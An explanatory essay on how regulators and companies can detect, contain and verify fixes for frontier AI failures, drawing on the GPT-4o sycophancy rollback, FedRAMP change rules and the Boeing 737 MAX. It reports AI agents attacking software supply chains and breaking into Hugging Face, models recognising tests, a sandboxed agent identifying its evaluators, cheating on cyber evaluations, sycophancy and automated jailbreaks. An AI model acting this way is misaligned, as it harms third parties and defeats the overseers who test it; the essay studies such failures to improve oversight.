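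Newer models are not reliably safer. In Anthropic's simulation, the rate of severe actions rose from 22% for Opus 4.7 to 39% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos 5 before it fell again. OpenAI reports that on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But later in September, AISI found that in its simulations Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra may be safer in ordinary coding work and more dangerous in the situations AISI constructed. A regulator would therefore need to know which kind of situation an old finding concerned.

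OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is a broader form of replay that doesn't start from known incidents. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the old reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Staff count the failures, predict how often they will happen after release and later compare the prediction with real use. According to The Decoder, the company tested the method on four GPT-5-series models with roughly 1.3 million conversations. Even if all 1.3 million had gone to one model without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 430,000. The dangerous failure in the hypothetical example is more than 20 times rarer than that, so it would probably not appear. Outside evaluators generally can't run this test on real conversations because companies keep those private, as OpenAI points out.

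A replay can be quick. Suppose the old model repeats a failure in one of every five replays. If its successor completes 14 replays without failing, investigators can reject the idea that it fails at the same rate, because a model with that rate would have only a 4% chance of passing all 14. The original runs in Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours, so 14 full replays in parallel would take a day or two.

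Confirming a fix through live use takes much longer. In the hypothetical example, six days without a noticed failure would show only that the failure rate is probably no higher than before. To show that a fix had made the failure ten times rarer, the company would need 60 days without a noticed failure, a ratio of 2.5.

Some findings don't depend on the model. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Closing that connection also protects against similar incidents with the next model. A slow investigation is therefore most likely to be useful when it covers the company's procedures as well as the model's behaviour.

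### Choosing how to do each task

A high ratio alone is not a reason to stop releases. If a late result is still useful, the work can continue while newer models come out, with replays to check whether each one has the same fault. A hold is a period in which a company may not release, expand access to or change a model until it meets a stated condition. The case for a hold is strongest when the task takes longer than the release interval, a late result would be of little use, and the harm could be severe or irreversible.

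Tasks with low ratios may be worth automating if software can recognise the right answer. One example is repeating a fixed test, which Levy and Perl would have regulators do after every material update. Other tasks need judgement or private records. A regulator can delegate these to the company or an outside body, and withdraw that authority if the work is poor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for outside audits: periodic deep assessments of slow-changing areas such as company governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. It also recommends that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. The same rule would be sensible for incident findings, although a lapsed finding should lead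 to a replay rather than an assumption that the fault has gone.

The table applies this reasoning to the eight tasks. The times come from the hypothetical example and from cases in AI and aviation, so they are rough guides. The ratios assume 24 days between releases.

| Task | Time needed (ratio) | Is a late result still useful? | What decides between automating, delegating and holding |
|---|---|---|---|
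| **Detect** | 6 days in the hypothetical (0.25); about 7 months for Anthropic's January incident (about 9) | Yes, because testers can try the same failure on current models | Automate if software can recognise the failure; delegate the search for unfamiliar ones; hold if a single missed failure could be catastrophic |
| **Contain** | Hours to restore an earlier version; 9 days for OpenAI to find and shut down every copy of its prototype in July (0.4) | Very little, because the harm continues in the meantime | Automate if a safe earlier version exists; hold before release if nobody could withdraw the model afterwards |
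| **Notify** | 1 to 15 days for a first legal report (0.04 to 0.6) | Partly, because victims can still secure their systems | Automate the alert; delegate the work of identifying who needs it to the company that has the records |
| **Sort** | 22 days from OpenAI's June 27 alert to the one it acted on (0.9) | Only a little, because a serious report may sit among minor ones | Automate the grouping of similar reports; delegate the ranking to people with no stake in the release date |
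| **Explain** | About 90 days (3.75) | Yes, if successors have the same fault or the cause lies in company procedures | Delegate to investigators with full access; hold if the fault is severe and containment may not last without an explanation |
| **Decide** | Same day for the A320 emergency order; another 222 days for the permanent directive (9.3) | Yes for permanent rules, no for emergencies | Automate responses that the regulator has agreed in advance; delegate routine cases; hold while a severe case is undecided |
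| **Correct** | Hours to change a filter; retraining may have to wait for the next release (about 1) | Yes, if later versions also get the correction | Delegate to the developer, which alone can retrain the model; hold the successor if it has the same severe fault |
| **Check the correction** | 1 to 2 days by replay (under 0.1); 60 days of live use to show a tenfold improvement (2.5) | Yes, because a failed correction can affect every later version | Automate the replays; delegate the design of new tests; hold if the fault was severe and the model may be recognising the test |

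## Automating monitoring

Software can repeat a check on every release or every conversation, which no review team could do by hand. It can do much of the work of detecting changes to a hosted model, rerunning a fixed set of tests, scanning use for known harms, grouping similar reports, and returning users to an earlier version.

An alarm is useful only if someone is required to respond to it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the staff who received it let the test continue. For each job, the table therefore suggests who should be responsible, as well as the input, the alarm rule and the action.

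| Job | Input | Alarm rule | Action | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a changed model | The same short requests, sent every hour | Replies differ by more than their normal variation | Rerun the fixed tests | The monitor's duty analyst, who asks the developer what changed |
| Rerun fixed tests | Saved prompts, settings and scoring rules | A score crosses a limit that staff set before the run | Pause the rollout, or open a case if the version is live | The manager who approves releases |
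| Scan use for known harms | Conversations and records of what agents did | A filter's risk score passes a threshold | Block the reply, or pass it to a slower filter and then a person | The head of the safety review team |
| Group similar reports | Alarms, complaints and incident reports, with the model version and settings | One version has far more reports than its share of use | Open one case for the whole group | A named investigator |
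| Return to an earlier version | A serious alarm and a saved earlier version | The alarm meets conditions that the company agreed in advance | Send new requests to the earlier version | An on-call officer who can stop a release at any hour |

Other arrangements could work, provided that the person who answers doesn't need permission from whoever wants the release to go ahead.

### Noticing that a hosted model has changed

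Detecting a modest drop in a model's refusal rate takes hundreds of requests, but checking whether anything has changed at all takes far fewer. This check uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), which some providers report with the reply.

If an update lowers the probability that a model answers "yes" to a fixed question from 93% to 91%, a monitor who sees only the answers would need about 2,900 from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the monitor can see the probabilities themselves, a handful of readings from each version may be enough to rule out the small fluctuations that occur even when the model hasn't changed.

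*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a trial of this method on 189 endpoints, the addresses where other software can access providers' models. The researchers checked each endpoint hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven providers. They put the cost at 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

All but three of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. When the researchers asked some providers to confirm changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 could therefore be false alarms.

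Frequent checks need a strict alarm rule. Hourly checks on 189 endpoints add up to 4,536 comparisons a day, so a rule with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 227 false alarms a day. A rate of one in a million would produce one roughly every 220 days, but the monitor would also miss more small changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this trade-off as a formal hypothesis test that starts by assuming the model's parameters haven't changed. The changes it considers include further training, new system prompts and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save computing power.

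Such an alarm doesn't show whether the new version is more dangerous, since a harmless edit to the system prompt could set it off. The method would also miss the removal of a separate safety filter, because the model's answers to innocent test questions would stay the same. Change detection is therefore most useful for deciding when to run fuller tests.

### Rerunning the same tests

A fixed test set makes versions comparable only if the testing conditions stay fixed too. AISI showed in mid-2026 that raising the cap on the computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability. A tester who raises the cap between two versions can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the model. The tester should rerun the older version under the new cap, or keep the old cap for comparisons and measure the new model's full ability separately.

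Large test sets also produce false alarms. If a company tests 200 behaviours after every update, each at the usual 5% significance level, about 10 tests would raise an alarm even if the update changed nothing. Dividing the 5% among the 200 tests limits the chance of any false alarm to about 5% per update. But detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% would then take about 1,100 requests per version instead of 430, or 220,000 for all 200 behaviours. That is feasible for short questions, but not for agent tasks that run for ten hours each.

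Stopping each test as soon as its result is clear can save effort. In 2026, AISI released optstop, a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

Monitoring also requires scoring the replies, which another language model often does for open-ended behaviour. Developers may report how often this judge agrees with people, but a high agreement rate can mean very little. If 2% of replies are dangerous, a judge that approves every reply will agree with human reviewers 98% of the time and miss every dangerous one. The share of bad replies the judge catches and the share of good ones it wrongly flags are more useful measures.

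With those two figures, testers can correct the judge's results:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If it flags 3% of a model's replies, the true failure rate is about 2.5%. If it flags 4% after an update, the true rate has risen to about 3.8%, so failures have risen by half while the share of flagged replies has risen by a third.

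The correction works only while the judge stays the same. If the judge is a hosted model, an unannounced update could make the tested model look safer or more dangerous. Testers should keep a set of replies that people have scored and check the judge against it before each round. In 2025, AISI published a statistical framework for assessing automated judges as part of the evaluation that uses them.

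AISI reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how much it flatters the user or agrees regardless of the truth. A test that phrases each question only one way could therefore miss a change that appears with other phrasings.

Tests built from real use are a partial answer. AISI's RealityTest, from June 2026, checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It is based on how real users ask that question and covers five languages in text and speech. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which has a new model answer recent conversations again, draws on a far wider range of requests. Both methods still depend on the judge's ability to recognise a bad reply.

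### Scanning use for known harms

The hypothetical chatbot from the previous section handles 100 million conversations a day and fails dangerously in 10 of them. Suppose its developer has a scanner that catches nine of those failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. The scanner would raise about a million false alarms a day.

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each alarm can check 210 in a seven-hour day, so the company would need about 4,760 reviewers. Each reviewer would see a real failure about once every 530 working days. Probably no one would still be reading carefully after two years of false alarms.

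A slower, more thorough filter can check the flagged conversations before people review them. It checks only about 1% of the traffic, so it can cost 100 times as much per conversation as the scanner for the same total bill. The table assumes that each added filter also catches 90% of the real failures that reach it and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless conversations.

| System | False alarms a day | Real failures that reach reviewers, out of 10 | Alarms per real failure | Reviewers needed |
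|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 1,000,000 | 9 | about 111,000 | about 4,760 |
| With a second filter | 10,000 | 8.1 | about 1,240 | about 48 |
| With a third filter | 100 | 7.3 | about 15 | 1 |

The second filter cuts the human workload by 99% and misses about one more real failure a day, assuming the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If the second filter is a similar model, it will probably also flag the crime novels and nurses' questions that the scanner wrongly flagged. If it kept 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, the company would still need about 1,430 reviewers.

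The failures that a second filter discards are probably the ones that look most like ordinary use, such as a wrong dose in a language the filter handles badly, or one harmful command in hours of routine coding. The second filter discards about 990,000 conversations a day, of which an average of 0.9 are real failures, so a company that spot-checked 200 of them at random every day would find a real failure about once in 15 years.

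Planting known failures works better. If staff insert 100 dangerous conversations into the traffic and 90 reach the reviewers, the true catch rate is probably between 84% and 96%. This tests only the kinds of failure that staff thought to plant. Staff also learn little from it about deliberate attackers, who adapt to the filter. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get past a system's safeguards on many different requests.

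A company can also monitor the total number of alarms without reading them all. If an update caused a new problem in one of every 1,000 conversations, a scanner that caught 90% of cases would raise 90,000 more alarms a day, a 9% increase that staff would probably notice. If the rare dangerous failure became ten times more common, the scanner would raise only 81 more, too few to notice among a million. Counting alarms therefore works for common problems, but someone still has to read individual cases to find rare and severe ones.

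### Grouping reports and going back a version

Reports are much more informative when software attaches the model version, system prompt, tools and customer to each one. Ten reports can then be enough to point to a version. Suppose ten users report similar overdoses, and four of them were using a version that handles 5% of traffic. If all versions were equally likely to make the mistake, the chance of four or more reports coming from that version would be about one in 1,000.

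A company that checks 1,000 groups every day should still expect about one such coincidence a day. An alarm gives an investigator reason to replay the conversations on several versions, but it does not by itself prove that the update is at fault. Software can also group two unrelated faults together because users describe them in the same words, and fixing one would then leave the other in place.

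When evidence does point to an update, the company can go back to the previous version, as airlines did with the A320 software. Whether software should do this without waiting for a person depends on the costs. Let *H* be the harm that acting immediately would prevent if the alarm is real, and *C* the cost of a needless return to the old version. Acting immediately is better if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds

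*C* / (*C* + *H*)

If waiting six hours for a human check would do nine times as much harm as a needless rollback, the developer should roll back after any alarm with more than a 10% chance of being real. The harm from a needless rollback, *C*, includes the return of any faults that the update had fixed. If the update fixed a serious security flaw, automatic rollback could be more dangerous than waiting. The developer therefore has to decide before each release which earlier version is safe to restore, and keep enough computing capacity ready to run it.

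### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The company withdrew the update within days because it had made the model markedly more sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer account, describes in unusual detail how automated checks can approve a bad update.

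OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT the previous May. For each one, staff tested many small changes to the training process separately and then combined them. The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data.

During reinforcement learning, software scores a model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring replies. OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so this signal probably encouraged agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

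The finished model then went through several kinds of review. Its results on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

A few of OpenAI's expert testers, who talked to the model before launch, said its behaviour felt "slightly off". The testers hadn't been looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

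OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague human objection. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but thumbs ratings had also become part of the training. A model that had learned to please users would naturally do well on measures of user approval, so the test largely repeated the bias it needed to detect. An automatic rollback based on the same ratings would probably have left the update in place.

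OpenAI began rolling out the updated model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Staff monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, they started restoring the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

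The withdrawal took about five days from the start of the rollout, much less than Anthropic's median interval of 24 days between releases. Even so, the faulty version had reached ChatGPT's general users before OpenAI recognised the problem. Extending the small trial might not have helped much, since its measurements were favourable.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its written standard for model behaviour, already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had not turned that section into a test that could stop a release.

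OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to treating problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some versions to volunteers before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

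The most important of these commitments is probably letting a tester's judgement block a launch. It could also delay good updates, because testers may feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. One famous failure doesn't show how often that happens, but a company could find out by recording each tester's verdict before launch and comparing it with what users later report.

### Tests that stop working

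A fixed test can become useless while the software that runs it still works. The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells security testing, so he has an interest in saying this, but evaluators elsewhere describe the same problem.

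Saturation matters most when a test is supposed to reveal new abilities. If a model completes 99% of a set of hacking tasks, its successor can be far more dangerous but score at most one point higher. An old safety test can stay useful for longer, because if a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, a later fall to 80% would still be obvious. Testers can therefore keep the old questions to check for regressions and write harder ones to look for new capabilities.

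Harder tests need to resemble real attacks. The Next Web reports that Irregular, a testing company, launched a benchmark in June 2026 in which models must run code on other machines, gain higher privileges and break into restricted networks. Slater argues that most tests still measure only basic skills and are far from showing whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

Models can also work out that they are in a test, as newer Claude models did when Anthropic simulated its own incidents. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. An agent that discovers this much could behave differently as a result.

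Cheating also makes scores hard to interpret. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer without doing the task, an automated scorer may record a success, so the score overstates the skill the test was meant to measure. The cheating may be more important than the score. Transect, a tool AISI released in autumn 2026, helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide which parts to investigate and check their interpretation against the full record. Evaluators still have to make the judgement themselves, but can do so without reading every line.

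### Harms outside the list and use outside the scan

Software can scan for a harm only after someone has described it. Ziosi and colleagues note the growing number of lists of AI risks, but methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. Ordinary complaints may be the best early source of information about harms that are not on any list. Software can group complaints that fit no existing category and send a sample to people with broad expertise. This will miss harms that users don't recognise or don't connect with the model.

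Automated monitoring also misses failures when it doesn't cover all use. A scanner that catches 90% of failures but runs on only 80% of use will catch 72% overall if failures are spread evenly, and less if the unmonitored 20% includes the riskiest activity, such as internal tests of an unreleased model or agents with access to the company's own systems. In 2026 outside reviewers found gaps of this kind in one company's internal monitoring, and the company then widened its coverage.

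Developers can check for gaps in monitoring by comparing two lists. The first, compiled from the company's computing bills and access logs, contains every place where a model is running. The second contains every place that has sent data to the monitoring system in the last hour. Any place on the first list but not the second should trigger an alarm, because a monitor that sends no data otherwise looks the same as a well-behaved model.

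### FedRAMP and automated evidence

The US government is already trying to replace periodic paperwork with automated checks in the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP mainly checks whether a service protects government data. It doesn't assess whether an AI model is safe in general, but it has to deal with products that change constantly.

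FedRAMP (2025) reproduced a complaint that, under the old process, reviewing a new product often took 12 to 18 months and a request to make a significant change took 4 to 12 months. At a pace of one release every 24 days, an AI company would have released 5 to 15 newer models while it waited for approval of one change. Companies therefore had a reason to maintain separate government versions of their services, and agencies could wait a long time for improvements.

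FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (February 2026) announced that providers could notify agencies of changes instead of asking permission. The process was optional for providers under Rev5, the older type of approval, but FedRAMP hoped most would adopt it by the end of the year. The program's Consolidated Rules for 2026, published in June, then required change notices. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the new rules apply from July 4 to new approvals under FedRAMP 20x, the faster scheme FedRAMP prefers, and from January 2027 to existing ones.

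FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) divides significant changes into three types, according to how much security risk they introduce.

| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies and FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary software patches and fixes | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
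| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, for instance by training on it | 30 and 10 business days before the change, then within 5 business days after finishing it and again after checking it |

This system is fast enough for frequent releases, but it would need different categories to work for frontier AI safety. Adding a much more capable model can count as an adaptive change, so agencies might not learn of it until two weeks after it arrived. That makes sense if the only concern is where the data goes, but a safety regulator would want earlier notice of a model that is much better at hacking, even if the data stays in the same place. The examples also don't show how to classify a model that a company has retrained but not renamed.

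Other parts of the rules would transfer more easily. Each notice must include the reason for the change, an analysis of its effects, and the approver's name and title. Providers must keep a year of notices in a machine-readable format. In an emergency they can make a change first and send the documents afterwards, so the paperwork needn't delay a rollback. FedRAMP can also require advance approval from a provider under a formal plan to correct its failings.

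Davis Wright Tremaine explains that providers must send a first report within 15 minutes for serious incidents in the most sensitive services, and within one business day for the mildest incidents in the least sensitive ones. These deadlines cover incidents that affect, or probably affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data, so an AI agent that attacked an unrelated company would not necessarily trigger them.

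Automated evidence has worked best where a computer can check a plain fact. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* rules for the second 20x pilot required providers to check machine-based security measures at least every seven or three days, depending on the level of approval, and human procedures every three months. Assessors couldn't rely on screenshots, except to judge the process that produced them. A failure of the checking process counted as a vulnerability, which is a sensible rule for AI monitoring too.

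Reasonable people can disagree about whether a chatbot is too agreeable, but not about whether a firewall blocks certain traffic. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a measure exists from evidence that it works. For example, a provider might show that it has set up a firewall rule, and then how much traffic the rule blocks. An AI company could similarly prove that a filter is running, but to prove that it catches dangerous conversations, the company would need the catch rates and planted cases described above.

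Results so far are promising but modest. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the program received 26 complete submissions in the summer of 2025 and finished reviewing only 13 during that phase, partly because of a government shutdown. Automation had made the evidence quicker to produce, but people still had to read it. In the second pilot (November 2025 to March 2026), FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions. It approved the first services on March 6 and six more providers by April 27. Reviews went faster when submissions used consistent machine-readable files and stated clearly what would count as a failed check.

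The search company Perplexity received the first full 20x approval at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" security level, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. ChatGPT had a Class C approval from the pilot. By early November 2026, seven products also had the new entry-level approval, Class A, and nearly 100 had started the process, including some from Anthropic. The first Class A approval came more than 17 months after FedRAMP announced 20x, so the fast process took a long time to build. These counts don't show whether automated evidence reveals more security faults than the old documents did.

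FedRAMP also tests whether approved services answer its messages. In July 2026 it emailed each service's security contact and followed up several times with those who didn't reply. FedRAMP (2026) reports that 652 services responded and 10 did not, and that it was preparing to revoke those 10 approvals. An AI regulator could run the same test with little effort, ideally overnight on a weekend.

Despite automation, FedRAMP's 2026 rules still require services in Classes B, C and D to have an independent assessment at least once a year. During the second pilot, assessors liked working closely with providers but were unsure how much of each service they had to test, and how deeply.

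## Delegating review to companies and outside assessors

Judging a frontier model takes more expertise than checking a cloud service's security, and few regulators have enough specialists to do it alone. One option is delegated approval, in which the regulator authorizes a company or outside body to make a safety finding and can withdraw that authority. Aviation regulators have relied on this for more than fifty years, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how it can fail.

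### How aviation delegates approval

The FAA can authorise a company to certify its own products under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, created in 2005. The company sets up a unit of employees who check designs against the rules on the FAA's behalf but stay on the company's payroll.

The FAA wanted company staff to handle well-understood, low-risk designs so that its own engineers could focus on safety-critical and novel ones, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA. It draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

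In Europe, an approved design organisation can classify a change to its product as major or minor and approve the minor ones itself. EASA still approves new aircraft types and most major changes. The classification is the weak point, because EASA may never examine a major change that the organisation wrongly calls minor. An AI company that decided which of its own updates were significant could likewise keep a significant update from outside review by misclassifying it.

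Regulation 376/2014 of the European Parliament and Council allows a different kind of delegation, in which a small organisation outsources its occurrence analysis to specialists approved by the national authority. Under recital 7, the organisation must keep control of the work and remains "ultimately accountable". Recital 28 adds that the authority should monitor the process and require further action when necessary. A small AI developer could similarly hire incident investigators it couldn't afford to employ, but it would still have to act on their findings.

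Aviation authorities keep the power to set the rules, choose what to delegate, take back a delegated decision and withdraw a company's authority altogether. A regulator has to know what the company is doing to use these powers well, and the FAA often didn't know what Boeing was doing on the 737 MAX.

### What the FAA delegated on the 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the MAX, a new version of its 737, in January 2012, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), which audits the FAA. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

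The MAX had new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

The FAA delegated more of the 737 Max's certification to Boeing as the project went on. By late 2013, it had delegated 28 of 87 detailed certification projects. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them, according to The Columbian. The delegated work included the flight-control and stabiliser plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the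 process, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

Meanwhile, Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful. Boeing did not submit certification documents about the change, according to the aviation news service AIN (2020). FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general they did not. The FAA therefore had some of the information it needed, but the people who could have reconsidered the delegation did not have it.

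Boeing also withheld an important safety finding. Its safety case assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the event in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA or its customers. Boeing also did not submit a revised 2016 assessment, which concluded that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic.

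The committee found several cases in which Boeing employees who acted for the FAA raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the FAA, because no rule required it. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure".

In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the plane's new flight control software, until after the first crash. Boeing's ODA, the unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf, also did not ensure its members were independent enough. An AI regulator that only checked whether a company had followed its own procedures could miss similar problems.

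### The decision to keep flying

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. About a week later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond to such a malfunction. The FAA had also decided that the permanent fix was to redesign MCAS, but it let other planes of the same type keep flying in the meantime.

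On December 3, FAA staff estimated the risk of this decision. The fleet was expected to reach 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years. Even assuming that 99 of every 100 pilots would respond correctly, the staff predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in that time if nobody fixed MCAS.

That forecast is a weaker case for grounding the MAX than it seems, because it covered 30 years and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, 15 crashes is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 in the 132 days between the two crashes, which gives roughly 113 aircraft-years of flying. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another crash in that time was therefore a little over 1%.

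The expected number of crashes depended heavily on the assumption about pilots. By a rough calculation, if half of them had failed to respond correctly instead of one in a hundred, it would have been about 0.6 over the same period. By withholding the simulator result, which was evidence against the one-in-a-hundred assumption, Boeing weakened the FAA's decision after the crash as well as its original approval.

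It is still unclear who at the FAA knew about the forecast. Ali Bahrami, then the agency's top aviation safety official, told committee staff that he was not familiar with its details. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after both crashes, testified that the agency had not known the root cause at the time. The committee disputes this, because the FAA knew soon after the first crash that a faulty sensor and MCAS had played a role.

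Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people, after another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The grounding lasted 20 months, as Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports.

Regulators acted faster on the A320 software fault in 2025 than on the MAX, although they also had only a partial explanation. Their choice was easier because airlines could restore an earlier version of the software in a few hours. The MAX had no safe earlier version of MCAS, so grounding it would have kept hundreds of aircraft out of service until Boeing finished the redesign. The danger still justified grounding it, because the interim fix relied entirely on pilots and the FAA had not tested its assumption about them.

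### Limits on delegation since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. For airliner features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must validate the underlying assumptions about human behaviour before delegating a compliance finding or the review of a safety assessment. Routine tasks are exempt. The Act also requires the FAA to approve each new member of an airliner manufacturer's ODA unit, and it prohibits the company from interfering with the unit members' work.

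The rule about assumptions might have made the FAA examine the four-second reaction time. But the rule only helps if the regulator can test an assumption independently. The Senate Commerce Committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

An expert panel required by the Act made 53 recommendations on delegation, 44 of them to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). HSToday reports that the inspector general later advised the FAA to document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, and to revise the method behind its crash forecast.

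The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in November 2019 and for individual 787s in February 2022. The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that, by October 2024, the FAA still had no criteria for returning that authority. The report also found that FAA managers had begun a request to expand Boeing's delegated functions without knowing about open investigations into undue pressure.

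On the day an AI regulator withdraws delegated review authority, it could avoid some of this trouble by publishing the conditions for restoring it. Otherwise, the regulator may end up doing the reviews itself indefinitely, or restoring the authority because it is short of staff.

Checking a delegate's work more often isn't enough. The FAA audited Boeing and its suppliers more than 300 times over three years, when its policy required 54 audits, yet production problems persisted. Final assembly of the 737 alone involves more than 2,400 processes. FAA inspectors chose what to audit partly from their own experience and rarely visited outside the first shift. They had no system for recording processes they had checked and found sound, so they couldn't calculate how much of the factory they had covered. AI auditors should record what they examined even when they find nothing wrong, so the next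 team knows what is left to check.

### An auditing system for frontier AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent auditors examine AI companies using confidential information. The proposal is designed for companies that change their models constantly. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. They are also unusually specific about what auditors can't yet do.

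The proposal combines deep, event-triggered and automated reviews. Auditors would do the deep reviews once or twice a year. A release or an incident would trigger an extra review, and a new training run could too.

When models are released every few weeks, it makes sense for audit findings to lapse once the conditions they depend on change, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts haven't agreed on how large a change should cancel a finding. Auditors will spend all their time renewing findings if every edit to a system prompt cancels one, but if only a newly named model does, they will miss unannounced updates that can matter just as much.

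Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company. A company may have a well-protected public model and a much riskier internal version, so an auditor who examined only the public model could misjudge the company's overall risk. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal version of this kind.

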